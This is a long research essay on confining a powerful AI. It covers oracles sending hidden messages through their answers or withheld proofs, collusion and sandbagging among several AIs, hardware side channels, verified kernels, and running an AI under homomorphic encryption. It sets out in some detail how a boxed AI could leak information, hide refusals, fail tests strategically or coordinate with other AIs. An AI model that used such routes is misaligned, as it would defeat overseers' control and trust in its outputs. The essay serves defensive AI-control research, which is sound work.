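Sarma and Hay list resetting an oracle after each question as a way to stop it from manipulating people over a long series of answers. The reset oracle that Häggström analyses can't remember which part of a hidden message comes next, but it may be able to infer this from the question. For example, if the operators ask whether a solution begins with 1011, a fresh copy can infer that they have already settled the first three bits. Since every copy runs the same program, each can work out the same message and send the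 part that comes next.

Häggström's oracle answers yes or no without a checker. If it used its answers to encode a message, it would struggle to hide the false ones. Each message bit matches the true answer about half the time by chance, so a 100-bit message takes about 50 false answers. If people later learn the truth about one answer in ten, the chance that they discover none of the lies is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

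A proof checker slows the message, because the oracle can signal only on questions where it could have earned a 1. If one question in ten is like that, 100 bits take at least 1,000 questions. But the checker also gives the oracle a better excuse. If someone later finds a proof that the oracle didn't submit, that doesn't prove the oracle lied, because an honest prover can also miss proofs through mistakes like those GPT-5.6 Sol made in Merlin-Bench.

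### Fixing the questions beforehand

Fischer suggests that people commit in advance to which question they will ask after each possible series of answers. The battery team could commit to asking all eight questions whatever happens. The prover's failures would then no longer affect what the team asks, but they would still affect what it builds.

The commitment therefore has to cover actions as well as questions. The prover can still choose among the possible endings, but people can examine them first and remove any they wouldn't accept. Twenty yes-or-no questions can lead to more than a million endings, too many to read one by one. A simple rule, such as "build the highest-ranked design that gets a 1, and otherwise build nothing", makes them manageable to examine.

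Fischer warns that this might severely handicap the operators, who may not be able to write a good enough strategy. A fixed strategy also doesn't always stop the AI from influencing the result. The alphabetical search follows a fixed procedure, yet withholding a single proof changed its result from 1011 to 1101.

### Running several different AIs

If one AI seems to be withholding proofs, people can run another. This works much better with a checker than with unchecked advice, because one valid proof settles the question whoever submits it. Suppose the operators give a question to ten AIs and release a 1 if any of them submits a valid proof. One capable, cooperative AI is then enough, even if the other nine withhold. If each AI withheld half its proofs, independently of the others, all ten would withhold on only about one question in 1,000.

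Coordination would remove that independence. Ten copies of the same AI are no better than one, and the commenter Alexei thought similar AIs might converge on the same harmful output. Using AIs with different designs should help, but Yudkowsky's argument and nshepperd's example suggest different goals alone would not stop them from cooperating.

Fischer also proposes giving AIs problems of varying difficulty to detect those that hold back. The operators could include questions that people have already solved. An AI that withheld 5% of its proofs at random would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of 60 such questions. A strategic AI could instead answer every test question and save its failures for the few occasions when they matter. Fischer concedes that the method doesn't seem completely safe as long as people can't reliably predict how hard a question is.

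### Making a refusal visible

With interactive proofs, operators can demand a certified "no" as well as a certified "yes", so the prover can no longer pass off a refusal as a "no". The battery team would see that the prover had left the first four questions unanswered, and wouldn't conclude that four chemistries were impossible.

Certified no-answers also give the prover more chances to stay silent. When the answer to a question is "no", an ordinary checker outputs 0 whatever the prover does. Once the operators ask for proofs of both "yes" and "no" answers, the prover can withhold either kind. If it can settle all 100 questions on a fixed list, it can choose any of 2^100 patterns of answers and silences.

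But the operators can now tell when the prover has failed to answer, so they can stop at the first silence. The prover can choose only where the record ends. For 100 questions, that choice carries less than 7 bits, as with the rule of stopping at the first "yes". Stopping at the first silence is the strongest of the replies because it limits the damage without assuming anything about the AI's goals or its relations with other AIs.

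The drawback is that an honest failure also ends the project. A cooperative prover that can settle 99% of questions will settle 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. If operators make exceptions for questions that look hard, the prover regains some of its freedom to stay silent.

### Isolated AIs that judge one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) relies on differences between AIs for a more ambitious purpose, deciding which of them to let out. Several very different superintelligent AIs run in separate boxes and can't communicate with people or directly with each other. Each can post an argument in ordinary language that it is aligned, ask to modify itself, or report a hidden message in another AI's post. The others vote on each post without seeing one another's votes. An AI earns a reputation by voting correctly, and it leaves its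 box once its reputation is high and several other high-reputation AIs have accepted its argument that it is aligned.

The protocol finds the largest set of AIs that usually agree with one another, called the consistent group, and treats that group's majority view as the truth, so no human decides which votes are correct. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, since honest students will agree and liars will have to guess.

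Negozio proves that this method finds the honest AIs if there are at least two of them. Suppose each honest AI votes wrongly 10% of the time. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The theorem assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees exactly half the time. After enough votes, the difference between 82% and 50% becomes obvious. With ten AIs, the chance of picking the wrong group after m votes is at most

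90 × e^(−2mγ²),

where γ is the amount by which chance may shift the observed rates of agreement. With γ set to 0.15, 200 votes reduce this to about 1%.

The assumption of 50% agreement rules out the kind of coordination that defeated Christiano's scheme. If six of the ten AIs vote to accept every post, they always agree with each other, so they form the largest consistent group and the protocol treats their votes as the truth. Negozio argues that truth is the only Schelling point because there is only one truth and infinitely many falsehoods, but "accept everything" is also easy for the AIs to find. A more careful AI could vote honestly on 198 posts, lie about the two that matter, and still agree with the honest AIs often enough to join their group.

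To prevent some coordination, the protocol starts no AI with unrestricted use of a large memory, since the AI might simulate the others and copy their votes. But an AI could guess that the others will accept everything without simulating them. The protocol also terminates any AI that the group finds guilty of hiding messages in its posts, and gives a large reward to the AI that reported it. Negozio argues that an undetected message can't have been received by anyone, but the intended reader could understand it and not report it.

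Negozio leaves open how to build the boxes or make the AIs different enough, and acknowledges that more boxes raise the risk that at least one AI escapes. If each box had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of twenty failed would be about 18%.

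## How hardware leaks information

The limits in earlier sections cover only the bits that the operators mean to release, but a running computer also produces heat, sound, radio waves and changes in its power use. The program can influence all of these, so it can leak information without anyone opening the box.

### Why computing has physical effects

A processor contains billions of transistors, switches that draw a little current each time they turn on or off. Far more of them switch during a hard calculation than when the processor is idle, so the machine's power use rises and falls with its work. The current heats the chip, which makes the fans speed up. Changing currents also produce magnetic fields and radio waves, and make parts of the power supply vibrate, which creates a faint sound. A program can shape these effects by choosing what to compute and when.

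In *Covert and Side Channels*, an MIT lecture, Yan (2025) groups channels by what an eavesdropper has to observe. Physical channels, such as power and sound, require measuring equipment near the machine. Timing channels require only the machine's response times, which an eavesdropper can measure over a network. Microarchitectural channels use internal parts of the processor, often through another program on the same machine.

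Yan describes a program that checks a password digit by digit and stops at the first mismatch, so its running time shows how many digits were right. A proof checker that stops at the first invalid line has the same weakness. A hostile prover could send about 20 bits by choosing where to put the error in a million-line proof. Reporting at a fixed time hides when the checker stopped from anyone who sees only the official answer, but the machine's power use may still drop at that moment. The checker should therefore keep up a constant level of work until the deadline, whatever it has found.

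Hardware can also leak information from the checker to the prover. If the two programs share a processor, the prover might infer sum-check's random numbers too early from small changes in its own speed, and use them to get a false claim accepted. Running the programs on separate machines is safer.

### How much a slow leak can carry

A channel that leaks one bit per second leaks 86,400 bits a day, while a box that answers one question a day officially releases one bit. Yan collected the faster rates in this table from published measurements.

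| Channel | Bits per second | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|
| One official answer a day | | 1 |
| One official answer every ten minutes | 1/600 | 144 |
| A slow leak | 1 | 86,400 |
| A processor's random-number unit | 7,000–200,000 | 0.6–17 billion |
| A cache shared by several processor cores | 1.2 million | 104 billion |
| Structures inside graphics processors | up to 4 million | 346 billion |

The last three need a receiving program on the same hardware. Operators can exclude such programs by running the box on its own machines, which they could not do in a data centre shared with other customers.

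A leaked bit can do harm only if something outside receives it and acts on it. The base rate in the counting bound may therefore be much lower for a leak than for an official answer, which people have promised to act on. But leaking one bit per second for a day multiplies the base rate by up to 2^86,400, so the bound guarantees nothing unless harm is impossible. Operators have to stop the leak or make sure nothing can receive it.

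Governments have accepted faster leaks than would be safe for a boxed AI. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains how to meet the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers. Under those criteria, a leak of more than 100 bits per second counted as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a leak of less than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings. A large archive of secret documents would take years to leak at that lower rate, so the limit may be reasonable for protecting one, but a hostile AI may need to send only a short message.

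A current US government control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, calls for organisations to look for covert channels and estimate their maximum capacity. The control isn't in the standard set, even for systems where a breach would do the most damage.

### The circuit that became a radio

A search process may find a channel that a box's designers haven't thought of. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The circuits were built on a board with ten transistors and programmable switches that could connect them in many ways. An evolutionary program chose the switch settings, tested each circuit on the real board, and bred new settings from those that scored best.

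The circuits were meant to oscillate at 25,000 cycles per second. A random network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond test to earn the score. Copper tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, acted as the aerial.

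Other circuits depended on equipment that Layzell hadn't meant to include. Some worked only while he had an oscilloscope plugged in to measure them, because current flowed to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains.

This shows that a search can use a physical path without understanding it and without anyone asking it to. It is weaker evidence that a boxed AI would find a way to send messages out. The evolutionary program could rewire an analogue circuit, and it got feedback from every test on whether a change had helped. A program on an ordinary processor can't rewire the chip, and an AI sending signals out of a box would get no feedback on whether anyone had received them, so it would have to work out the channel by reasoning.

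A prover trained on the checker's verdicts does get such feedback. If some pattern of activity could disturb the checker's hardware and turn a rejection into an acceptance, training might reward that pattern. This is another reason to keep the two machines apart.

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in a simulation, because the experimenter decides in advance which physical effects to include. Layzell's simulation of the oscillators included all the stray electrical effects he expected, and the simulated circuits still failed to oscillate. A mathematical model of a box has the same limitation, since it covers only the channels its designers included. This also suggests a defence, which is to run the AI inside a computation that physical effects can't influence, so that no search can discover them.

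### Why information gets out more easily than in

Dalrymple (2022), in *Side-channels*, argues that it is much harder to stop information from leaving a computer than from entering a program. An outside observer can use any physical effect of a computation to learn about it, with accurate clocks, sensitive microphones and magnetic sensors. Distance is the best protection, but it is imperfect because even a distant observer who receives an answer can see when it arrives.

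A computation is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same output. A program inside such a computation has no instruments for measuring its physical surroundings. A multiplication gives the same product whether the room is hot or cold, so the program can't infer the temperature from the result. As long as the machine computes correctly, the program can learn only what follows from its inputs.

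Dalrymple therefore thinks people could stop an AI built for one task from learning particular facts about human psychology or viruses, on two conditions:

- The AI's inputs must not depend on facts about our world. They should be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds had built the AI. Games of Go that the AI plays against itself meet this condition.
- The AI must run in a sandbox with no clock, network access, randomness or other source of unpredictable results, on memory that corrects its own errors.

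The first condition excludes today's language models, which learn from human writing. A prover trained only on pure mathematics would come closer to meeting it, although the questions it is given would still reveal something about people. Sum-check conflicts with the ban on randomness, because the checker has to send the prover random numbers. Truly random numbers reveal nothing about the world, but the prover should receive them at fixed steps in its computation so that it can't learn anything from their timing.

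#### Rounding errors

Even correct arithmetic can reveal something about the machine that did it. Computers round most fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A program can therefore determine from the total whether the machine added the small numbers first. When a machine splits a large sum among eight processor cores, the total can reveal the split in the same way.

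Dalrymple replied that binary numbers and this way of storing fractions are natural choices that other civilisations would probably make too, and that designers should remove details that vary between manufacturers. The critic answered that each design choice still reveals a few bits and that these add up. Neither side knew how many bits an AI would need to identify its hardware well enough to attack it.

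#### Memory faults as a clock

Another commenter doubted that a sandbox can remove every clock. If a pattern of memory use tended to cause errors after a certain time, a program might time other operations by counting those errors. Thompson's earlier circuit, which Bird and Layzell also describe, makes this worry more plausible. It learned to tell a slow signal from a fast one without a clock or timer, apparently by using a stray electrical property of its chip. *Memory DisOrder* (2026) describes a side channel that uses the order of memory operations and needs no timer. Banning clocks is therefore not enough, although Dalrymple's conditions also rule out unpredictable ordering.

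Dalrymple replied with figures from a US government study of large computing clusters, which found between 0.2 and 20 memory errors per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of errors in the whole run is therefore between

0.2 × 1 million / 1 billion = 0.0002 and 20 × 3 million / 1 billion = 0.06.

Even at the higher figure, the chance of any error is only about 6%. In a training run a thousand times as long, the expected number of errors would be between 0.2 and 60. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a forum post that builds on this argument, adds that such errors are random, so they can't teach the AI anything useful.

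This answers the worry about accidental errors, but only partly answers the worry about errors that a program causes on purpose. The study's rates come from machines doing ordinary work, and deliberately caused errors needn't be random. Dalrymple's better evidence is that blockchains already run programs deterministically, since thousands of computers must reach the same result. Operators of a box could likewise run two copies of the AI on separate machines and stop both if their results ever differed.

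Large AI systems are harder to run this way because they use many graphics processors at once, and the order in which the processors finish can vary. Dalrymple thought a laboratory could keep the order fixed with no noticeable loss of speed, but didn't expect any laboratory to do so by default.

Even a perfect sandbox would not stop the outgoing leaks. An AI that knew nothing about its hardware couldn't tune a radio signal, but it might guess that any physical computer uses more energy for hard work than for easy work. It could then alternate between the two in a pattern, in case someone was monitoring its energy use.

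### What the seL4 proof covers

Programs on one machine can also leak information to each other. The kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, has to prevent this. Researchers have proved more about seL4, a very small kernel, than about almost any other. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a policy on which programs may send information to which.

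The proof compares two runs of the machine that differ only in a secret held by one program. If the policy forbids a second program from learning the secret, everything the second program can observe in the model of the kernel must be the same in both runs. Murray and colleagues assume that every program on the machine is hostile, knows the kernel's code, and cooperates with the others, which makes the theorem well suited to confining an AI in a box.

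The proof covers storage channels, which pass information through something one program can change and another can inspect. In an example from a technical bulletin from Multics, an early operating system, one program either fills the last space on a disk or leaves it free. Another program then asks for space and learns one bit from whether the request succeeds.

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) explains that seL4's proofs have no concept of time, so they can't support any claim about timing channels. For example, a program could delay the next one by making a long request to the kernel just before its own turn ended.

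seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is open about the other gaps. The hardware must work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proofs don't apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model of the hardware includes every relevant channel, which the seL4 developers know to be false.

### Time protection

Caches cause many timing leaks. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If program T's data pushes program S's data out of the cache, S runs more slowly when it next needs that data. S can measure this delay to infer which part of memory T has used, even though the kernel never let either program read the other's memory.

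Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed that kernels should separate programs in time as strictly as they separate them in memory. Their version of seL4 does this in three main ways:

- It divides the larger caches, giving each program its own part.
- It resets the smaller caches and other internal state whenever it switches from one program to another.
- It makes every switch last as long as the slowest possible one. Otherwise, the time needed for the reset would reveal how much the previous program had changed.

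Tests on x86 and Arm processors found state that software couldn't reset, including in the parts that guess which instruction or data the program will need next. The Trustworthy Systems research group's project page, *Time Protection*, concludes that complete protection isn't possible on current hardware.

In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues added the missing reset to a processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for designing chips. Their new instruction, fence.t, clears the state and takes the same time whatever the processor did before. It needs only about 0.4% more chip area.

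Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) proved in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that one program can't learn another's secrets through these timing effects if the kernel keeps each program's memory accesses within the right part of the cache and the hardware meets a list of requirements. The theorem covers only a single processor core and excludes leaks through heat, power, sound and radio.

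They also measured a leak between two programs that share one copy of the kernel. Each use of the channel carried 0.0096 bits, which would amount to nearly one bit per second at 100 uses per second. With separate copies of the kernel, the measurement fell to 0.0001 bits, no more than statistical noise.

#### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The work stopped when its funding ran out and restarted in 2025 with money from Cyberagentur, a German government agency. Cyberagentur's *Ecosystem Formally Verifiable IT* lists the project's aims, which include verifying fence.t and proving that an untrusted program can't leak information through microarchitectural timing. The project runs until September 2027.

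Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reported in September that the proof for seL4 was still unfinished. The team originally planned to record every memory address the kernel touched, but this left existing proofs broken in more than 685 places, even after some repairs. The team now fixes the permitted addresses for each program in advance and proves that the kernel never follows a reference outside them. Sison says this has removed the main cause of the breakages. The team still has to finish the proof for an abstract model of the kernel and then extend it to the C code. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, began to work out that second step.

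*Granite* (2026) proves what a small RISC-V processor that works on several instructions at once can leak through its timing. The researchers could complete the proof only after they accounted for multiplication time, which can reveal whether one of the numbers is zero. Earlier work on verified software for RISC-V had missed this leak. So a failed proof can expose a channel that nobody had listed, if the model describes the hardware in enough detail.

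### Graphics processors

A powerful AI would probably run on many graphics processors (GPUs), which the seL4 work doesn't cover. Some recent GPU research is about closing particular leaks. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) studies a leak between GPUs that share a host computer's memory. The signal depends on how many separate blocks of memory a program uses. Adding 256 megabytes of dummy memory use made the differences indistinguishable from measurement noise, and giving the programs separate memory controllers nearly removed the leak. The researchers haven't yet measured the full overhead of the dummy memory use in a working service.

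*Mirage* (2026) addresses a timing leak in services that run language models. These services save intermediate results to answer faster when a new request begins like an earlier one, so a fast reply reveals that someone has sent a similar request. *Mirage* still uses the saved results but delays the reply so that the total time looks like that of a request with no saved results. This defence is designed for outsiders who can see only response times. A box that always reports at a fixed time already hides these timing differences, but neither method hides the GPU's power use.

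Manufacturers also offer confidential computing, which encrypts data while a machine is using it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's version protects a model's weights and text in GPU memory and on the links between chips. This stops the owner of the host computer from reading them. It does much less against a hostile program inside, which can still vary how much data it sends and when. (Running the AI itself under encryption would address a different problem, by making the leaks uninformative.)

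### One-way links

Operators have to get questions into the box without letting anything back along the same path. Sison explains why an obvious method, shared memory that the operators' program can write to and the AI can only read, leaks information. When the AI reads the memory, it changes what is in the cache, and the operators' program can then detect that its next access is faster or slower. The AI can therefore send a message by choosing what to read, even though it isn't allowed to write to the memory.

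Sison compares several remedies. Copying the data into separate memory during a switch closes the channel but adds about 19–34% to the time for each page of data. Reserving part of the cache for the shared memory wastes space, since typical Arm boards can divide theirs into only 16 parts. Loading the shared data into the cache before each switch still leaks information if there is too much data. The team is now using an experimental RISC-V chip whose cache can reset one part at a time, and is adding the fixed delay that the reset needs.

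A box that receives its question before it starts doesn't need any of these. The operators can load the question, physically disconnect the input, and then switch on the AI. If they have to send data later, they can use an optical fibre with a light source at their end and only a detector inside the box. The official answer can leave through a similar fibre pointing the other way, with hardware that sends one pulse at the fixed time.

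### Shielding and distance

Metal enclosures weaken radio waves, filters smooth the power supply, and thick walls absorb sound. But weakening a signal doesn't remove it. For a common type of random noise, the capacity of a channel in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies it uses, in cycles per second, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. Suppose B is 1,000 and shielding reduces the signal to a millionth of the noise. The capacity is then about 0.0014 bits per second, or 125 bits a day. A ten-minute run could leak about 0.9 bits on average, so short runs help as much as better shielding.

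These figures depend on how well the operators know S/N. They may measure the signal at one frequency while the AI uses another, or a listener may have a better receiver than theirs. Like mutual information, capacity describes an average, so it doesn't strictly limit what a single message could achieve.

Other equipment can carry the signal out despite walls and distance. *Side Channels Are Common* (Schneier, 2024) describes research which found that a computer's ordinary microphone can pick up traces of its computations, which then travel in recordings and internet calls. The operators should therefore keep microphones, phones and other networked devices out of the shielded room.

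They can also make the signal less informative at its source. A machine that always draws the same power reveals less about its work, so a controller could run useless computations whenever the AI's workload drops. This is Lampson's masking applied to electricity. It wastes energy, and small variations remain because the controller can't match every change exactly.

### Logs, crash reports and other unplanned outputs

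People also carry information out of a box while running it. If the AI crashes, an engineer will want to know why. A program that can crash in 4,096 distinguishable ways can send 12 bits by choosing one, and a crash report that includes a gigabyte of memory contains 8 billion bits. Activity logs, temperature alarms, disk-space warnings and electricity bills can carry messages too.

The operators should decide before the run what happens to each of these records. A crash should produce an ordinary 0 at the fixed time, and nobody should read the logs. In Alice's design, the thermite destroys only the proof checker, so the operators would also have to destroy the AI's own disks and memory. They also shouldn't return broken parts to the manufacturer.

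This makes the system very hard to repair. After a long run of 0s, the operators would have to consider a loose cable as well as hard questions and withheld proofs as possible causes. They can reduce the problem by first testing the same hardware with a simple program they trust, but some faults will appear only when the real AI is running.

Safety researchers may also want to inspect the AI's internal workings for signs of hostile goals. The readings they take are outputs too, and the AI might arrange its internal state to influence whoever sees those readings. An automatic test that reports a whole-number score from 0 to 100 releases less than 7 bits, while a researcher who browses the network's internal activity may see billions of bits.

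## Running the AI under encryption

Shielding weakens the signals a computer gives off. Encryption leaves them as strong as before but makes them meaningless to anyone without the key. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano proposed using homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, to run the whole AI:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's program and everything it needs to know. They use a public key, which can only encrypt, and keep the secret key somewhere else.
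2. A computer runs the encrypted program for a fixed time. The AI's answer comes out encrypted too.
3. The operators stop the AI and run an automatic test on its answer, still under encryption. The result is one encrypted bit.
4. Whoever holds the secret key decrypts that bit and nothing else.

In Christiano's example, the answer was a design for a second AI, and the test checked whether that AI was certifiably friendly. If the design passed, the operators would run the second AI under encryption and decrypt only its output. Commenters doubted that anyone could write a test for friendliness, but the box works with any automatic test, including a proof checker.

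Some readers also doubted that a computer could run a program it can't read. Christiano answered that a program is data. The computer runs a public interpreter (a program that carries out the instructions in another program) and gives it the AI's encrypted code as input.

### Computing on hidden bits

A toy scheme shows how this is possible. The secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, take a random multiple of 101, add a small random even number, and then add the bit. Two encryptions of 1 might be

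707 + 6 + 1 = 714 and 404 + 4 + 1 = 409.

Decryption divides the number by 101 and takes the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. For example, 714 leaves a remainder of 7, so it decrypts to 1.

Someone without the key can still calculate with these numbers. Their sum, 1,123, leaves a remainder of 12, which decrypts to 0. Adding gives 1 only when exactly one of the two bits is 1, an operation called XOR. Their product, 292,026, leaves a remainder of 35, which decrypts to 1. Multiplying gives 1 only when both bits are 1, an operation called AND. With XOR, AND and the constant 1, people can build any computation.

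The small even numbers hide the key. Without them, every encrypted 0 would be an exact multiple of 101, and anyone could look for the common divisor. But they also cause errors, because the remainders grow with each multiplication. Multiplying 292,026 by 409 again should give an encrypted 1, but the remainders multiply to 35 × 5 = 175. That is more than 101, so dividing the product by 101 leaves 74, which decrypts to 0.

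Craig Gentry solved this problem in 2009 with a step called bootstrapping. The computer runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with a small remainder. Bootstrapping is slow, and it assumes that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe.

### Why a detectable effect would break the encryption

An encryption scheme is secure in the usual sense if nobody with feasible computing power can tell which of two messages of the same length was encrypted, except by guessing. Christiano argues that an AI that affected the outside world would make it possible to tell without guessing.

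Suppose the lights dim in 60% of the runs with the AI but in 50% of the runs with a harmless program of the same length. Someone could toss a coin to choose one of the two programs, encrypt it, run it and watch the lights. Guessing "AI" when they dim and "harmless" otherwise would be right with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55%. The computer, the lights and the observer would together form a procedure that breaks the encryption. If no feasible procedure can break it, the AI can't have affected the lights.

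The same argument applies to any other measurable effect, without requiring a list of channels. But it treats the surroundings as part of the attack, so the encryption has to withstand any computation that physics allows, including quantum computation. Christiano believed that Gentry's scheme would withstand it.

The AI can't predict what any of its calculations will look like in the hardware, because each encryption uses random numbers that the AI never sees. In the toy scheme, a 1 might appear as 714, 409 or many other numbers. This is a problem for one commenter's suggestion that an AI that knew the public key could try out encryptions until it found some that formed a useful pattern in the hardware.

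Another commenter suggested that the AI could send Morse code by alternating between pausing and computing. Christiano replied that an encrypted program can't pause, because the computer running it can't read the encrypted bits and so can't skip work based on their values. To choose between x and y according to a hidden bit b, the computer calculates both and then computes b·x + (1 − b)·y. This takes the same steps whatever b is, so people watching couldn't even tell if the AI had given up.

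Kanpak and Unat tested this on small language models in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026). Their system picks each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model. For three prompts, it used the same number of bootstraps at all eight steps measured. Running times differed by at most 1.8%, less than the variation between repeated runs of the same configuration. The operators have to fix the length of the text beforehand, because the computer can't detect when the model has finished.

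Kanpak and Unat didn't measure power use or radio emissions. Both depend on the encrypted numbers the machine handles, so by Christiano's argument the operators could publish complete recordings of both without revealing anything.

Encryption also protects the proof checker from the prover. If both run inside the same encrypted computation, the prover can't learn the checker's random numbers from small changes in its own speed. The prover receives only the inputs that the operators' program gives it, in the order the program sets.

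### What the encryption leaves exposed

The machine that holds the secret key handles unencrypted information, so leaks from it matter. Christiano suggested doing this work on a quantum computer, which could probably guarantee that nothing leaked. Operators can also keep the machine far away and use it only twice, to create the keys and to decrypt the final bit.

Decrypting reveals more than one bit to the key machine. In the toy scheme, the machine first finds a remainder, such as 35, that depends on the numbers used in the calculation, and then checks whether that remainder is odd. In CKKS, the approximate scheme that most encrypted language models use, someone who sees decrypted results can sometimes recover the key. Kanpak and Unat avoid this by never returning a decrypted result to the server. But a box has to release its result, so the key machine should reduce it to a single bit first.

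The people who run the encrypted computation could also cheat. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, so they could encrypt a 1 and submit it as the test result. They could instead submit parts of the AI's encrypted answer, and if the key machine accepted repeated requests, they could recover the whole answer bit by bit. Designers of encrypted language models usually assume that the server follows the rules. A box needs trustworthy people at the computing site and a key machine that decrypts once and then stops.

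Encryption does not protect the decrypted bit. The AI can still withhold an answer, and a faulty test can still produce a false 1. But a false 1 is the worst that a bug in the test can cause. In an ordinary box, an answer that exploited the bug might take over the checking machine, whereas here it can only change encrypted data. Researchers are already building such tests. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) screens for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules, while a language model runs on encrypted data.

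The guarantee depends on certain lattice problems being hard to solve, where a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Kanpak and Unat estimate that the best known attack on their settings takes about 2^141 operations, and they claim security only against ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that no better attack exists, and such a proof would also settle P versus NP. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is a reminder that assumptions about a problem's difficulty can fail, although it doesn't break lattice encryption.

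Breaking the encryption wouldn't automatically free the AI, which still couldn't see its own encrypted form. But anyone who had recorded the machine's emissions could then decrypt them, even years later.

### How much slower an encrypted AI runs

In 2010 Christiano guessed that an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower on dedicated hardware, and hoped researchers could eventually reduce this to 100 times. Critics of encrypted boxes now put the slowdown at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, and measurements from 2026 fall within that range.

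They use Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor. Without encryption, the processor has to read about 16 gigabytes of weights from memory at least once to process a prompt or generate a token. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes about 5 milliseconds. The real time is somewhat longer, so the true slowdowns are somewhat smaller than these estimates:

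| Task for Llama-3-8B | Unencrypted, at least | Encrypted | Slowdown, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a prompt of 128 tokens | 5 milliseconds | 94.5 seconds | 20,000 times |
| Generate one token | 5 milliseconds | 1,569 seconds or more | 300,000 times |

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the first encrypted time and cut it to 25.3 seconds with eight processors. Kanpak and Unat estimated the second because one step of the model wouldn't fit in their processor's memory. They did run GPT-2 small, a much weaker model from 2019, from start to finish. The first token took 1.29 hours, and the system then produced 6.6 tokens an hour.

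At 1,569 seconds per token, a proof of 1,000 tokens would take 18 days and a million tokens of reasoning would take 50 years. Long texts would take even longer than this rate implies, because each new token requires more computation than the last. For Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, Kanpak and Unat project that the computation per token rises about 31-fold as the text grows from 32 to 2,048 tokens.

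These systems also encrypt less than a box would. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's weights as public and encrypts only the user's text and the calculations that depend on it. Anyone who copied the weights of a dangerous AI could run it without the box. Encrypting the weights too would replace many multiplications with a kind that takes more computation. An AI trained without encryption has already run on exposed hardware, so a complete version of the scheme would also encrypt the training, which is a far larger computation.

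Approximate arithmetic can also change the AI's output. When Kanpak and Unat compared a small encrypted model with its unencrypted original, the two usually chose the same tokens, but for one prompt length the first token was different. One wrong symbol can make a proof invalid, and the checker would then reject it. The operators would therefore get a 0 more often when the AI had found a correct proof.

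The technology is improving quickly. You et al. ran BERT-Base, an older language model, in 24.6 seconds, while an earlier system took 602 seconds on the same type of processor. Another improvement of that size would still leave Llama-3-8B more than 10,000 times slower at generating text under encryption. For now, encryption suits small provers and short answers, but the AIs that people most want to confine are large and give long answers.

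### Perfect secrecy on a quantum computer

Terrisse, who has written a series of posts on cryptographic boxes, wanted one that didn't depend on any unproved assumption. This requires perfect secrecy, where the encrypted data reveals nothing about the original, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Terrisse planned to use a quantum scheme by Min Liang that was supposed to provide perfect secrecy and made programs at most three times slower.

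Four months later, Terrisse's *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* reported a flaw in Liang's scheme. A basic operation in quantum computing flips a second bit only if the first bit is 1. In Liang's scheme, the encrypted data didn't change when the first bit was 0, so anyone running the computation could read that bit by checking for a change. In the same way, a program that repeats itself every two steps for one input and every three for another would reveal which input it had.

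Terrisse repaired the scheme by changing the key along with the data, but the repair covers only some quantum operations, too few to run every program. *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (Yu, 2014) proved that any deterministic scheme that can run every program with perfect secrecy needs exponential overhead, even on a quantum computer. *On Statistically-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (Lai and Chung, 2017) reached the same conclusion for schemes that allow a tiny leak. Perfect secrecy with one machine and a tolerable slowdown therefore looks unachievable.

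### Splitting the AI between three computers

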